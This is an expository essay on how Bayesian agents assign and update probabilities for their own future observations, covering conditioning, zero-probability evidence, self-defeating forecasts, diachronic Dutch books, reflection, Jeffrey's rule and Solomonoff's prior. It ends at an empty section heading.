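# How formal agents assign probabilities to their own future observations and keep them consistent

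## Why an agent needs probabilities for what it has not yet observed

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should change with evidence. Its core ideas go back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and both philosophers and statisticians now rely on them. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every statement under consideration and revises these probabilities as new evidence arrives. The revision works only if the evidence already had a probability before it arrived. This requirement is easy to meet for someone watching the weather from a window, but it is a serious difficulty for an agent that is part of the world it predicts, that reasons by formal proof about its own sensors, or whose predictions influence what it later observes.

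In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An observation, often called a "percept" or "sensor value", is a value that the agent receives from its sensors. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) divided the agent into two parts, a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator holds a probability for each state the world might be in and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. The policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history of observations, then selects the next action. It can use the estimator's probabilities in place of the raw history because they contain everything in the history that bears on the present state of the world.

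royf (2012), in *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described much the same design. A commenter objected that the update formula presupposes knowledge of how the world produces observations, and an agent that only receives observations does not have that knowledge. royf replied that the designer can supply it. The builders of a Mars rover know the planet's gravity and can write it into the software. They do not know the wind at the landing site, so they start the rover off with probabilities for various winds and leave the rest to measurement. Either way, the agent begins its life with expectations about what its instruments will show.

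### Bayes's rule and its divisor

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "it is raining", and let E be a possible observation. The prior probability of H is P(H). The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of observing E if H is true. Conditioning means replacing the probability of H by the earlier probability of H given E, once the agent observes E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as two moves. The agent drops to zero every possibility that E excludes, and then scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1. In symbols:

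P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The last expression is Bayes's rule, which philosophers often defend with arguments about bets that guarantee a loss. Its divisor, P(E), is the total probability of all the possibilities in which E occurs. To find it, the agent adds up the ways E could come about:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose rain has probability 0.3, and a sensor that shows either "wet" or "dry" is right 90% of the time whatever the weather. The sensor can show "wet" because it is raining and the sensor is right (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or because it is not raining and the sensor is wrong (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The agent should therefore give "wet" probability 0.34 and "dry" probability 0.66. If "wet" appears, the probability of rain rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. If "dry" appears, it falls to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.045. Dividing by 0.34 accounts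 for how often the sensor gives a false alarm on a dry day. People who guess at this problem tend to ignore those false alarms and say 0.9 after "wet".

For an agent that also acts, the divisor (the probability of the observation) can depend on the action. Kaelbling and her co-authors give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell holds a goal that the robot would recognise, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with probability 1/3 for each plain cell. It tries to step east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end keeps it in place. Before it looks, it should expect to see the goal with probability 1/3 and a plain cell with probability 2/3. It sees a plain cell, so it rules out the goal and divides the probabilities of the other cells by 2/3, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four cells. Had it tried to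 step west instead, a plain cell would have been just as likely, but seeing one would have led to 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0.05. If the robot tries east a second time and again sees a plain cell, its probabilities become about 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The divisor now depends on the next action, because the robot should expect to see the goal with probability 0.22 if it tries east again and 0.68 if it tries west.

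An agent also needs P(E) before it observes anything, to plan. The later steps of a plan can depend on what the agent sees, so comparing plans requires the probability of each possible observation. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a plan as a tree, with an action at each node and one branch for each possible observation. The value of the tree is the immediate reward plus the average value of its branches, weighted by the probabilities of the observations.

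In the rain sensor example, suppose the agent loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting caught in the rain without one. Without the sensor, it does best to carry the umbrella, since leaving it at home loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units on average. With the sensor, it can carry the umbrella after "wet" and leave it at home after "dry". The expected loss is then 1 after "wet" and about 0.23 after "dry". These readings have probabilities 0.34 and 0.66, so the average loss is 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.23, or about 0.49. The sensor is therefore worth about half a unit, which the agent can work out before taking a reading only because it has probabilities for both readings.

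### The average of the possible posteriors

The probabilities after an observation, which statisticians call posteriors, stand in a fixed relation to the prior:

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Probability of rain afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.34 | 0.794 | 0.27 |
| dry | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| | | Sum | 0.30 |

The sum is the 0.3 with which the agent began, and this is no accident of the numbers. Either E occurs or it does not, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E), and rewriting each term as a product gives

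P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

An agent cannot expect, on average, to become more confident in a hypothesis H by making an observation. Much of this literature calls this property conservation of expected evidence, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; probability theorists call it the law of total expectation. If the agent is nearly sure of seeing weak evidence for H, it must also assign a small probability to seeing strong evidence against H. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, because they held that witches pretend to be good. Both findings cannot raise the probability of guilt, because the average of the resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each finding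 is, must equal the prior.

The equation also shows that P(E) depends on the agent's other probabilities. If the agent keeps the two posteriors for rain but assigns "wet" a probability of 0.5, the average of the posteriors is about 0.42. The agent then assigns rain a probability of 0.3 today but expects to assign it 0.42 after the reading. Because it expects this before it knows the reading, it has a reason to assign 0.42 now.

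All of this concerns whether the agent's probabilities are consistent with each other. If an agent believes its sensor is right 90% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time, its probabilities still satisfy the equation, but it will make poor forecasts.

### Theories, proofs and inconsistency

Some agents draw conclusions by proof, either alongside probability or instead of it. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check whether a given sequence is a proof. An agent's axioms might describe its sensor, the wiring behind it and the conditions outside, and the agent could then derive what the sensor will show.

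A theory is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, an inconsistent theory proves every statement that its language can express. Suppose a theory proves both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". From "it is raining" it follows that either it is raining or the moon is cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is cheese. The same argument proves any other statement, including "this action is the best one available" and its negation, so an agent that acts on whatever it can prove would have no way to choose.

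Under the standard axioms of probability, every logical truth has probability 1. An agent that meets this requirement and is certain of its theory's axioms must assign probability 0 to anything the theory refutes. Real reasoners do not meet the requirement, because they have not worked out all the consequences of what they accept. Their uncertainty about statements that logic already settles is called logical uncertainty.

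### How an observation can go wrong

An unlikely observation makes a Bayesian agent change its beliefs a lot, as it should, and this does the agent no harm. An observation is harmful when the agent had given it probability zero, when the agent's theory had proved it would not occur, or when the prediction itself changed it.

An agent cannot use Bayes's rule to update on an observation to which it assigned probability zero. Suppose the agent with the rain sensor was certain that the display would show "wet" or "dry", and one morning the display is blank. The joint probability of each hypothesis and a blank display is zero, and so is the probability of the blank display itself, so Bayes's rule yields 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the same problem arises when an agent reasons about its own actions: if it is certain that it will not do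 something, it cannot calculate what would happen if it did.

An agent can try to give every consistent possibility some positive probability, a norm that philosophers call regularity, but this fails when the possibilities form a continuum. For example, if an agent spreads its probability evenly over every bias a coin might have, from 0 to 1, the hypothesis that the bias is exactly 0.5 gets probability zero. Yet nothing seems wrong with the agent's opinions, and the probability of heads given that bias is plainly 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi took conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(A | B) can have a value even when P(B) is zero. Others would give the fair coin an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Andrey Kolmogorov's approach treats the zero-probability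 condition as the limit of a series of wider conditions, each with positive probability, but the answer can depend on which series the agent picks. These proposals help more with the coin than with the blank display, because they let an agent condition on a zero-probability event for which it had prepared an answer, and the agent with the sensor had never considered a blank display.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) argues that an agent should not carry on as before when an event to which it gave probability 1 fails to happen. In his view, the failure discredits the agent's whole probability distribution and every forecast that comes from it.

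Suppose an agent reasons by proof, and its axioms state that its sensor shows "wet" only when it rains and that it never rains in July. The agent derives that the sensor will not show "wet" on the 4th of July, but on that day it does, perhaps because of a garden hose. If the agent adds the reading as an axiom, its theory becomes inconsistent and proves every statement, including that each possible next step is the right one. This differs from observing an event of probability zero, which leaves the agent with no next step. If the agent refuses to record the reading, it stops learning from its sensor. Löb's theorem causes further problems for theories that describe the agent's own proofs.

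In both of these cases, the agent's beliefs had no effect on what it would observe. That assumption suits an agent outside its world, like Demski and Garrabrant's video game player, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller, but not an agent that is part of what it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of agent decoupled and the second embedded. Other agents may form beliefs about an embedded agent and act on them, so an accurate model of its surroundings has to include the agent itself. Its forecasts then help cause what it observes. Some forecasts come true for that reason, while others, called self-defeating predictions, are false because the agent made or believed them.

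### A light that depends on the forecast

In a simple example of a self-defeating prediction, a device reads an agent's probability p at noon each day that a lamp will come on, and switches the lamp on if and only if p is below 1/2.

If p is below 1/2, the light comes on, and the accurate probability would have been 1. If p is 1/2 or more, the light stays off, and the accurate probability would have been 0. So p always differs from the accurate probability by at least 1/2, and by exactly 1/2 only when p is 1/2.

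A forecast can be correct even when the device's behavior depends on it. If the device instead switched the light on with chance 1 − p, a forecast of 1/2 would be exactly right, because the chance of light would also be 1/2. As p rises from 0 to 1, the chance of light falls continuously from 1 to 0, so it must equal p at some point. In the original device, the chance jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold and never equals p.

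Understanding the device doesn't help the agent either. Suppose the agent knows the rule and can inspect its own probability that the light will come on, which is 1/2. It concludes that the light will stay off and lowers its probability to 0. The rule now implies that the light will come on, so the agent raises its probability to 1, and the rule again implies that the light will stay off. The same problem arises when a mathematical sentence replaces the light. *Logical Induction* (2016) examines a sentence that is true exactly when a particular algorithm gives it a probability below 80% on a particular day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sets the threshold at 50% and compares the case to the unexpected hanging, a puzzle about a prisoner who learns that he will be executed on a day he does not expect.

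The light also makes the agent fail a very weak version of calibration, the usual standard for judging forecasts over many days. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happens on about 70% of the days on which the forecast is 70%. If the days are sorted into those with forecasts below 1/2 and those with forecasts of 1/2 or more, the light is always on in the first group and never on in the second. An agent that alternates between 0.49 and 0.5 will find the light on half the time, so its overall record looks excellent, but its forecasts are badly wrong in each group. Choosing the forecast at random does not help as long as the device responds to the number the agent finally settles on. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) presents the case as a contest between a weather forecaster and Nature, in which Nature sends snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow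 is below 1/2, and credits the result to 1985 papers by David Oakes and Dawid.

A 1982 theorem of Dawid's makes this particularly awkward for Bayesians. It shows that any agent that forecasts by conditioning a prior over sequences of observations is certain that it will be calibrated. Belot doubts that such certainty is rational. He proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending a sequence, one of them can always spoil the forecaster's calibration, whatever the other writes. For Dawid, these sequences are rare because the agent's own prior gives them a total probability of zero, so he and Belot disagree about what it means for failures to be rare. Whoever is right, anyone who can read the agent's probability can build the light.

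It does show how a self-defeating prediction can lead back to probability zero. On each day the agent gave at most 1/2 to what then happened, so its prior assigned probability at most 1/1024 to the first ten days' observations. Each further day at least halves that probability, so the prior assigned probability zero to the whole infinite sequence that the agent observes. Bayes's rule still applies each day, because each observation can have a probability well above zero when it arrives.

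## Consistency before and after an observation: the arguments since 1967

Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability do not require an agent to condition on what it observes, because they constrain only the probabilities it holds at one time. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives probability 0.5 to E and 0.4 to A and E together. Its probability for A given E is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. On Tuesday it observes E and sets its probability for A to 0.6. The agent's probabilities satisfy the axioms on both days. Bayes's rule does not forbid the change either, because as algebra it only relates Monday's probabilities to one another.

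Anyone who thinks the agent should have moved to 0.8 therefore needs a further argument. The one philosophers have discussed most is based on betting.

### A sure loss for agents that do not condition

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent who considers each bet fair. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend the axioms of probability. In the early 1970s David Lewis constructed one, with bets on two days, against agents that do not update by conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives its general form.

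Suppose the agent above already plans on Monday to give A probability 0.6 if it observes E. That day it buys a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if A is true. It considers this price fair given E, and the bookmaker will refund the money if E does not occur. It also bets $0.10 at even odds that E will occur, which it considers fair because it gives E probability 0.5. If E occurs, the bookmaker returns on Tuesday and offers $0.60 for the ticket. The agent sells because its probability for A is now 0.6.

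| What happens | Ticket bought on Monday | Even bet on E | Ticket sold on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E occurs | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| E does not occur | 0 (refund) | −0.10 | no sale | −0.10 |

Whether A is true makes no difference, since the agent no longer holds the ticket. It loses because it buys at 80 cents and sells at 60, and the bet on E only spreads that loss over both outcomes. In general, the loss is P(E) times the gap between the conditional probability and the planned one, here 0.5 × 0.2. If the planned probability were 0.9, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet and win 5 cents.

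The bookmaker must know the agent's plan in order to choose which side of each bet to take on Monday. An agent that chooses its new probabilities only after seeing E, by no rule that anyone could know beforehand, does not face a certain loss. The betting argument is therefore only an argument against planning to update other than by conditioning, which is less than might seem necessary to close Hacking's gap.

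Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would see the loss coming and refuse Monday's bets. Briggs finds a 1993 reply by Brian Skyrms compelling. Even if the agent refused, the conflict would remain, because on Monday it already thinks the price it will accept on Tuesday is 20 cents too low. An updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy using its Monday probabilities, would rule out the Tuesday sale in advance.

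David Christensen asked in 1991 why beliefs at different times should have to agree. Believing A and its negation at once is a fault, but he likened changing from one belief to the other to a disagreement between two people. A bookmaker could also profit from two people whose probabilities for A are 0.8 and 0.6, but that would not make either of them irrational. Briggs answers that reasoning and planning take time, so a person's earlier and later beliefs ought to be more consistent with each other than those of two strangers.

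Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends a similar view against Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, who hold that only an agent's present mental state bears on whether the agent is rational. He imagines someone who watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out. That person should think one apple is left, but it is hard to explain why without a norm that ties later beliefs to earlier ones. Critics worry that an agent may no longer know what it used to believe. Schwarz replies that conditioning is a norm on the process by which one belief state turns into another, and that the agent never has to look up the old state and decide whether to adopt a revised copy of it.

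### The reflection principle

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of bets to defend a broader demand, the reflection principle. An agent's present probability for A, given that its later probability for A will be r, should be r:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

An agent that satisfies the reflection principle treats its later self as an expert. If it is certain that it will give rain probability 0.7 tomorrow, it gives rain 0.7 today. If it does not know what it will think tomorrow, its present probability is the average of the probabilities it might hold then, weighted by how likely it considers each. The rain sensor example produced the same kind of average, but the principle covers changes of mind from any cause, not only from evidence. Logical inductors have an approximate self-trust property of this kind.

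The Dutch book also works when E in the table is the statement that the agent's probability for A on Tuesday will be 0.6. If the agent gives this statement probability 0.5, and gives A probability 0.8 conditional on it, the agent loses 10 cents as before.

But the same bets also guarantee losses for people who are reasoning well. Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. By the reflection principle, a woman who knows she will take it tonight should be 99% sure today that she can fly. If she stays at 0.1%, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today that pays $1 if she can fly, for a tenth of a cent, and sell it back to her tomorrow for 99 cents. She is certain to lose 98.9 cents, yet nobody would advise her to believe that she can fly.

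In William Talbott's example of ordinary forgetting, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this particular dinner. He will still remember that he has spaghetti on about 10% of evenings, so his later probability for having had it tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle would require him to assign that same probability now, even though he can see that he is eating spaghetti.

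Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock replied that the principle describes a mildly idealised thinker, Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. His errors cancel on average, so he can trust his later self. Most people know of biases of their own that do not cancel, so they would be unwise to copy him. Briggs adds that the counterexamples do not require anyone to take the drug, only to give some probability to a future lapse, and admitting that one is fallible can hardly be a mistake.

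This casts doubt on Lewis's bets too, since they have the same structure as van Fraassen's. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Briggs thinks this is no reason to distrust every Dutch book that runs over time, and distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. An incoherent agent has beliefs that cannot all be true, while a self-doubting agent suspects itself of incoherence, perhaps with good reason. Briggs tells the two apart using an observation from G. E. Moore. It would be odd to believe "it is raining and I do not believe that it is raining", but anyone can coherently suppose it because it could be true, whereas nobody can coherently suppose that it is both raining and not raining.

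The woman can likewise suppose that tomorrow she will be wrongly sure that she can fly. She predicts this change of mind without endorsing it, whereas the agent in Lewis's argument plans its change of mind, and its own Monday probabilities count against the plan. This seems to me the right distinction, though it makes the case for conditioning depend on what an agent endorses, and the money only illustrates that case.

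### What conditioning implies about later beliefs

Ned Hall, Simon Evnine and Adam Elga each proposed that an agent should defer to its later self only if it expects that self to be well informed and to reason well. Briggs turns this into a principle that one can prove. Suppose an agent is certain that it will learn exactly one of the statements B1, B2, ..., Bn, that the statement it learns will be true, and that it will condition on it. Its later probability for A will then be r exactly when it learns one of those Bs for which P(A | B) = r. Summing over these Bs only,

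P(A | P_later(A) = r) = Σ P(A | B) P(B) / Σ P(B) = r × Σ P(B) / Σ P(B) = r

In the rain sensor example, the agent will later assign rain a probability of 0.794 only if the sensor reads "wet", and its present probability of rain given "wet" is also 0.794. If several readings led to 0.794, the average over them would still be 0.794.

Neither the woman who expects to take LSQ nor the man at dinner has to satisfy the reflection principle, because she is not certain that she will condition on true evidence and he expects to lose evidence that he now has. Briggs subtracts a correction from the later probability r, equal to the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what the agent's evidence will support. In one of Maher's examples, a magician called Persi reports the result of a fair coin toss. The listener is 90% sure that Persi knows the result and thinks that otherwise he is guessing,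 but also knows that Persi is eloquent enough to make any listener certain. If Persi says "heads", he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The correction is therefore 0.05, and the listener's present probability for heads, given later certainty of heads, should be 0.95. For LSQ, the correction cancels the drug's entire effect, and the woman's opinion about flying does not change.

Briggs accepts the principle in a case where others reject it. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens offered a case like this as a counterexample, arguing that expecting contrary evidence is not the same as having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now.

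The proof also assumes that an agent knows its own probabilities. Samet (1996), in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards*, starts from the idea that an agent's posterior is its prior conditioned on the information that made it change its mind. The agent has that information in exactly the cases in which it holds that posterior, so the posterior should equal the prior conditioned on the agent's holding that posterior. Samet proves that this equality holds if and only if the prior is the average of the possible posteriors and the agent is, with prior probability 1, certain of its own posterior beliefs.

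His counterexample has two states of the world, each with prior probability 1/2. In state 1 the agent gives probability 1/3 to state 1 and 2/3 to state 2. In state 2 it gives 2/3 to state 1 and 1/3 to state 2. The posteriors for each state average to the prior of 1/2, so conservation of expected evidence holds. But the agent gives state 2 probability 2/3 only in state 1, so the prior probability of state 2 given that posterior is zero, not the 2/3 that the reflection principle requires. If the agent could tell what it believed, it would work out which state it was in. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore weaker than the reflection principle.

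An agent that always updates by conditioning may also be unsure that it will do so. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that conditioning entails reflection, and Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2007 that the argument confuses the opinions an agent might in fact reach with those it thinks it might reach. Spohn (2023) has since added a backward-looking counterpart to van Fraassen's reflection principle.

### The list of possible observations

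Lewis's bets and Briggs's proof both assume that the agent has a list of possible observations before it looks. Each observation has a positive probability, and exactly one of them will occur.

If the statements an agent might learn can be true together, conditioning on the one it learns can give the wrong probability. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. If the contestant conditions on "door 3 is empty", the probability of door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also rise to 1/2 after "door 2 is empty", so the contestant can expect the rise before the host opens a door. These two statements are both true when the prize is behind door 1. However, "the host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" cannot both be true, and conditioning on either leaves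 door 1 at 1/3, provided the host chooses at random when both doors are empty.

The list can also be incomplete, as it was for the agent whose display went blank. The agent could make the list exhaustive by adding an entry for "anything else", with probability 0.01, say. But this entry lumps together a blank screen, a flicker and an error message, and the agent has no opinion about how likely each of these is when it rains. It can condition on having seen neither "wet" nor "dry", but that is less information than it has. The betting argument doesn't help here, because on Monday the agent cannot price a ticket that depends on an event it has never thought of.

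An agent may instead have foreseen E and given it probability zero, which leaves Bayes's rule undefined. The agent can follow Popper and Rényi and set P(A | E) at 0.8 directly, but the betting argument gives it no reason to adopt 0.8 after seeing E, even though it most needs guidance for such observations. The guaranteed loss is 10 cents when P(E) is 0.5, a fifth of a cent when P(E) is 0.01, and zero when P(E) is 0. The bookmaker could drop the even bet on E and just sell the ticket at 80 cents and buy it back at 60. The agent would then lose 20 cents if E occurred and nothing otherwise, but it sees no loss in this arrangement because it is certain that E will not occur.

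### Evidence that leaves the agent uncertain

Lewis's argument also assumes that an agent cannot be mistaken about what it has observed. Richard Jeffrey thought that experience rarely makes anything certain. In his best-known example, someone glimpses a tablecloth in a poorly lit room and comes away with probability 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. No statement about the cloth has become certain, so there is nothing to condition on. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities x1, ..., xn of some exclusive and exhaustive statements E1, ..., En and averages the old conditional probabilities with these weights:

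P_new(A) = P_old(A | E1) × x1 + ... + P_old(A | En) × xn

If the cloth is linen with probability 0.9 given that it is green and 0.2 given that it is blue, and the glimpse gives green a probability of 0.6 and blue 0.4, the new probability of linen is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. When the new probability of one colour is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The rule is sound only if the glimpse doesn't change the probability of linen given each colour, and in that case it follows from the probability axioms.

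The rule does not specify how to arrive at the 0.6. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz argues in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) that it leaves a serious gap. The 0.6 cannot depend on the glimpse alone, since someone who knows that the household owns mostly blue tablecloths should end up with a lower probability.

Fixing how strongly a glimpse counts is also not enough. Suppose a first look raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. If a second look from the same spot multiplied them by 3.5 again, the probability would reach 0.84, and a third look would raise it to 0.95. But a second identical look provides almost no new information, while a look from another angle might provide much more. The person's probabilities for the colour do not record which kind of look came before.

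### What a sensor signal makes certain

Schwarz asks how to build a robot that learns from a camera. The camera's signal never determines what is in front of it, because a small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a larger one further away. The designer might attach fixed probabilities to the possible causes of each signal, but every new signal would then erase what the robot had learned about those causes. A better design stores the probability of each signal given each state of the world and applies Bayes's rule. If the robot is also to learn how reliable its camera is, these probabilities have to be among its other opinions, and its updating is then just conditioning on the signal.

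Schwarz argues that this requires only a distinct tag for each signal, which can be a bare label such as "A" or "B", and that the robot needs no beliefs about the electrochemistry of its own wiring. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding tag. He calls statements about the world "real" and the tags "imaginary", by analogy with complex numbers. Each elementary possibility in the robot's probability space is a pair of a possible world and a tag.

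In his version of the tablecloth case, the robot starts with probability 1/3 each for red, green and blue. The tag I has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. The robot should therefore expect I with probability 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/6. When the robot receives I, its probability for green rises to (1/12) / (1/6) = 1/2, and its probabilities for red and blue fall to 1/4 each. It also becomes nearly certain that a second look from the same place will produce I again, whatever the colour, so that look would barely change its probabilities.

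If one ignores the tags, the robot's opinions about colour have changed by Jeffrey's rule, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The tags supply the weights that Jeffrey left unexplained. The robot becomes certain only of the tags, and Schwarz holds that a tag makes no claim about the world that could turn out false. He hesitates to call the robot's probability for a tag a degree of belief, since its function is to encode how the robot would revise its other opinions if the signal came.

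The construction also satisfies most of the conditions on the list of observations. The robot receives one signal at a time, and the designer gives every possible camera signal its own tag, so the tags are exclusive and exhaustive. A blank display would count as another signal. The prior must still give each tag a positive probability overall and a sensible probability given each state of the world.

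### Keeping earlier beliefs when the evidence gets worse

Tags need some notion of time. If the robot rolls towards a wall and receives a signal indicating 5 metres, then one indicating 4, it should not conclude that the wall is at both distances. Schwarz has the robot learn "this tag, now" and later convert it into "that tag, a moment ago". This conversion is not conditioning, because the robot gives up one certainty for another as time passes.

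Schwarz's 2025 paper concerns beliefs about who one is and what time it is. In its example, a man decides on Monday to build an exact copy of himself and his surroundings. By Saturday the copy is awake, with the same experiences and apparent memories as the man. Many philosophers hold that beliefs should match one's present evidence, which on Saturday seems neutral between being the man and being the copy. Schwarz thinks the man should remain confident that he is the original, because he knew on Monday what he would experience on Saturday, and an experience he fully expected gives him no reason to change his mind.

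If the man becomes unsure whether he is the copy, a bookmaker can exploit him. On Monday he pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if he once went to school. On Saturday he suspects that he may be the copy, which never went to school, and sells the ticket back for $0.60, losing $0.30. By the same reasoning, if he feared that a lump in his neck was cancer, he could have 100 copies of himself made with harmless lumps and then conclude that he was probably one of them.

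The 2018 model helps explain why the present signal cannot settle the matter. The man and his copy receive the same signals and hence the same tags, but the new probabilities depend on the old ones as well as on the tag. If the man was certain on Monday which tags would come, conditioning on them changes nothing. In the later paper, Schwarz instead appeals to a general principle of keeping beliefs on which the new information has no bearing, because he thinks conditioning handles questions about one's own place and time badly.

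Expected forgetting is harder for Schwarz to handle. Suppose a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, with probability 1/3 each. A woman sees the red chest opened on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she sees the treasure, someone resets her overnight to the state she would have been in had the chest been empty, so on Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests in every case. Schwarz advises that she should return to 1/3 for each chest whatever she saw, since nothing she learned can affect her state on Wednesday. On the alternative view that only genuine memories count as evidence, her probability for blue would go to about 1 if the treasure is there and to 1/2 if it is not. Weighted by her initial probabilities, these values average 2/3, although she began at 1/3.

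If an agent must base its later beliefs on its earlier ones, they depend heavily on its initial prior. Schwarz concedes in the 2018 paper that an agent with a strange enough initial prior could condition correctly on every signal and still take the sight of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Philosophers disagree about whether there is exactly one rational initial prior or many, and his model is compatible with either view.

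## Priors over every possible sequence of observations: Solomonoff, AIXI and their limits

Any prior makes assumptions that suit some worlds and not others. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seemed to avoid this problem. It gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations and assumes little more than that some computer program could have produced them. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) examines whether such a prior can be universal. An old argument by Hilary Putnam limits how universal it can be.

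The agent in this setting receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. The setting is still general, because computers already store camera pictures and sensor readings as bits. Before each symbol arrives, the agent assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. The probability it assigns to any finite sequence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive symbol.

### Laplace's rule of succession

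A much older prior shows what is at stake. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, covers an agent that has seen n symbols, s of them 1s. The agent should give the next symbol the following probability of being 1:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating the symbols as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, starting with a uniform prior over the bias, and conditioning on each toss. The agent first gives each symbol probability 1/2, and after three 1s in a row it gives another 1 probability 4/5. Neither symbol ever gets probability zero, so the agent can always condition on the one it sees. The probabilities are also easy to calculate.

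But Laplace's rule uses only the number of times each symbol has appeared, not the order. If the sequence is 010101..., an agent that follows the rule gives the correct next symbol probability 1/2 after 0101 and only 3/7 after 01010. Its predictions are no better after a million symbols, because every hypothesis behind the rule treats the symbols as independent tosses. A designer could add the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, then patterns of period three, then the binary digits of π. Solomonoff proposed adding every pattern that a program can produce.

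### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can run. It reads its input from left to right and writes its output from left to right, without ever erasing. Toss a fair coin to choose each bit of the input. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with chance 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's prior M gives a sequence x the probability that the output begins with x:

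M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that make the computer print x

Each program in the sum ends at the last bit that the computer had read when it finished printing x, so that no run of coin tosses counts twice. To predict the next symbol b, the agent takes a ratio:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) compares this to drawing a sequence from an urn by describing it. A million zeros are easy to describe and therefore likely to be drawn. A record of a thousand coin tosses is shorter, but it is less likely to be drawn because the only way to describe it is usually to write it out.

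Suppose the agent has seen 0101, and suppose for simplicity that only three programs could have printed it:

| What the program does | Bits read so far | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| alternates forever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| prints 0101, then only 1s | 6 | 1/64 | 1 |
| copies its remaining input to the output | 7 | 1/128 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The copying program consists of a three-bit instruction and the four coin tosses it has copied so far. It represents the hypothesis that the observations are random, which is how a prior over programs accounts for chance. The three programs' weights add up to 19/128. The alternating program contributes 1/8 to the weight on 0 as the next symbol, and the copying program contributes 1/256, so the probability of 0 is (33/256) / (19/128), or about 0.87. If the next symbol is 0, the six-bit program is ruled out and the copying program's weight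 halves, which leaves the alternating program with 32/33 of the remaining weight.

Solomonoff's prior behaves rather like Laplace's rule on a long run of 1s. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) gives the probability of a 0 after n 1s as about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. For most n this is around 1/n, compared with Laplace's 1/(n + 2). But a number like a million has a short program, so the agent assigns a higher probability to a 0 after exactly a million 1s than after 873,214.

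### How much the agent can lose

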